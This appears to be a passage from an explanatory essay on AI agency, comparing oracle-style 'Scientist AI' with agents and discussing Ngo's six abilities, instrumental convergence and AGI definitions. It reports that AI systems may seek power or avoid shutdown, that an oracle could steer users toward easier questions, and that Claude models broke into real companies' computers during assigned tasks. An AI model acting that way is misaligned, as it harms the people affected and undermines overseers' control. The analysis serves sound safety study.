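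Scientist AI has also been proposed as a guardrail for agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the predictor estimates the likely consequences. Adding a guardrail seems a more realistic aim than a world without AI agents, but the safety of the combination then depends on how much the agent can do without the predictor's approval.

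Developers would have good reasons to build the loop. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that AI doesn't strictly need agency to exceed human performance. But they say that human feedback is slow and expensive, which creates pressure to make systems more autonomous, and they expect the AI with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous. If one company's researchers had to approve every experiment and a competitor's agent could run a hundred overnight, the first company would be tempted to drop the approvals. These incentives are a reason to expect agents, but they don't prove that general ability requires them.

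It is unclear whether a system could become good enough at prediction without learning to plan. Humans developed their general intelligence by pursuing goals in a complicated world, and an AI might need similar training. Even a system that only answers questions has to decide which arguments to explore when it has limited time, just as a chemist who wants to know whether a compound is stable has to decide which calculation to do next.

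But planning a calculation is different from planning to change the world. The chemist could plan the whole calculation without caring whether the compound is stable. Inner planning would become worrying if the system started choosing calculations or answers for their effects on people.

An oracle rewarded for accuracy over the long term would have an incentive to influence its users, as did the recommenders that Krueger and colleagues studied. Genewein and colleagues point out that it could learn to get users to ask easier questions. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove the incentive.

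A prediction can still influence events. Suppose a respected oracle predicts that a bank will probably fail. Customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the oracle had predicted that the bank was safe, customers would have left their money there and the bank would have survived. Either prediction would have been accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the system did not exist or did not affect the world. This gives the oracle a single question to answer, but the answer could be wrong about the real world, where customers do read the prediction.

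### A stronger account of agency

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a more demanding account of agency for arguments about whether advanced AI would seek power. It lists six abilities that a system can have to different degrees. The examples in the last column are partly illustrative.

| Ability | What it involves | A system that largely lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model that doesn't represent itself or its outputs |
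| Planning | Considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | A system whose training allows only short plans |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows fixed rules whatever the result |
| Scale | Being sensitive to effects far away and far in the future | An assistant that cares only about today's calendar |
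| Coherence | Being unified in carrying out the plan it judges best | A group of AI systems with conflicting goals |
| Flexibility | Adapting plans as circumstances change | A system that makes one plan and can't revise it |

Ngo suggests that a calculator probably has none of these abilities, while a navigation app is consequentialist to a limited extent because it routes people around traffic jams. An oracle could be highly intelligent and still lack planning or consequentialism. On this view, intelligence doesn't guarantee agency, because whether a system develops these abilities depends on what its training rewards.

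Ngo prefers this list to the usual definition in economics, where a rational agent maximises expected utility, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, much as McGregor and colleagues could interpret any system as an ideal agent. We have no reason to expect a rock to resist being moved, even if we describe it as maximising its utility by lying still. Ngo also thinks that the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have, and we may not know this about a new kind of AI.

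The list has weaknesses too. Ngo doesn't present it as complete or precise, and researchers would need a test for each ability before applying the list to a real system. These tests would probably have to examine how the system reasons because past behaviour alone, as with the clockwork mouse, may not show whether it is planning.

AIXI shows that even an ideal agent can have some of the six abilities and lack others. It considers every possible plan, judges each one by its total reward and revises its choice in every cycle, so it has the highest possible degree of planning, consequentialism and flexibility. But it lacks self-awareness in Ngo's sense, because it cannot represent itself as part of the world. It could learn that some events stop the rewards, but not that they do so by destroying the machine it runs on.

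### From agency to power-seeking

The main argument that advanced AI would seek power is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that certain subgoals, such as getting more resources and not being switched off, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. For instance, a system whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible could prove more with more computers, and couldn't prove any after someone switched it off.

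The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the further claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. The broad definition of an agent does little to support the step from the first claim to the second. Controlling a power station might help a thermostat keep a room at 20 degrees, but a thermostat can't consider acquiring one. AlphaGo does plan, and it would play better with more computing power, but its plans consist only of Go moves, which can't get it that power.

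For a system to seek power because power is useful, several of Ngo's abilities have to come together:

1. It must understand that its own position in the world, such as whether it is running and what it controls, affects its results.
2. It must be able to find plans that involve gaining power.
3. It must choose plans by their outcomes, without a rule that excludes these ones.
4. Its goal must be large or long-term enough to make power worth the effort.
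5. It must stick to the plan and adapt it when people resist.

A coding agent that fixes a payroll bug has some of the abilities this requires, since it plans and adapts. But its task takes only minutes, and controlling a data centre would hardly help it. An agent instructed to maximise a company's market share over ten years would be much closer to the kind of system the argument describes. Both systems are agentic and could contain the same model.

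Whether an AI seeks power also depends on its goals. An AI could have all six abilities to a high degree and never seek power if its goal was to remain under human control. Another with few of them could seek power because its training had made power a goal in itself. People could also hand power to a system that never sought it, for example by letting it make a growing share of a government's decisions.

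The three pillars proposed by Bengio and colleagues aren't enough on their own to separate these cases. A chess program has a few affordances, a clear preference for winning and considerable intelligence about chess, yet nobody fears that it will take over. Bengio and colleagues claim that such danger requires all three, not that having some of each is enough.

Calling a system agentic therefore doesn't establish that it is dangerous in this way, or that it is safe. The Claude models that broke into real companies' computers did harm while pursuing their assigned tasks, and a goal-free predictor could help someone design a weapon. Ngo also warns that the scale of a system's goals can grow. Humans evolved in small groups, yet some now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come. An AI trained only on short tasks might likewise pursue the goals it had learned on a much larger scale.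 A safety assessment would have to examine the system's goals and how far ahead it plans.

### What "general AI" means in 2026

Most people in the field call general AI "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but they disagree about whether it must be able to act without supervision. Genewein and colleagues, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, use the term for a system that performs at the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. In their view, current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Neither definition requires the system to act without supervision, and they explicitly discuss AGI that isn't agentic.

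Genewein and colleagues' definition isn't entirely neutral about whether a general AI must be an agent, though. It is formally based on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. An oracle can be scored only if its answers count as actions, and Genewein and colleagues say that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text. They therefore use "agentic" for systems that plan and pursue long-term goals, and "agent" for a much wider class.

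Other developers have included autonomy in the definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", and his description of it in a 2024 essay includes the ability to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks autonomously. Under either description, an oracle that only answered questions would not qualify, even if it could answer every open question in science.

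In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost any situation, including very new ones. Minai argues that even a robot waiter would need autonomy and its own motivation to cope with unexpected events, and that any such agent must have basic drives, notably self-preservation. On this view, nobody can build an AGI that is perfectly aligned with people's wishes.

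The waiter is a good example of a job that an oracle can't do. But much of Minai's conclusion that AGI would be hard to control follows from defining AGI as a system that acts on its own behalf and tries to preserve itself. Someone who successfully built Scientist AI could accept the whole argument and reply that the system wasn't AGI in Minai's sense, although it might make many of the discoveries an AGI would.
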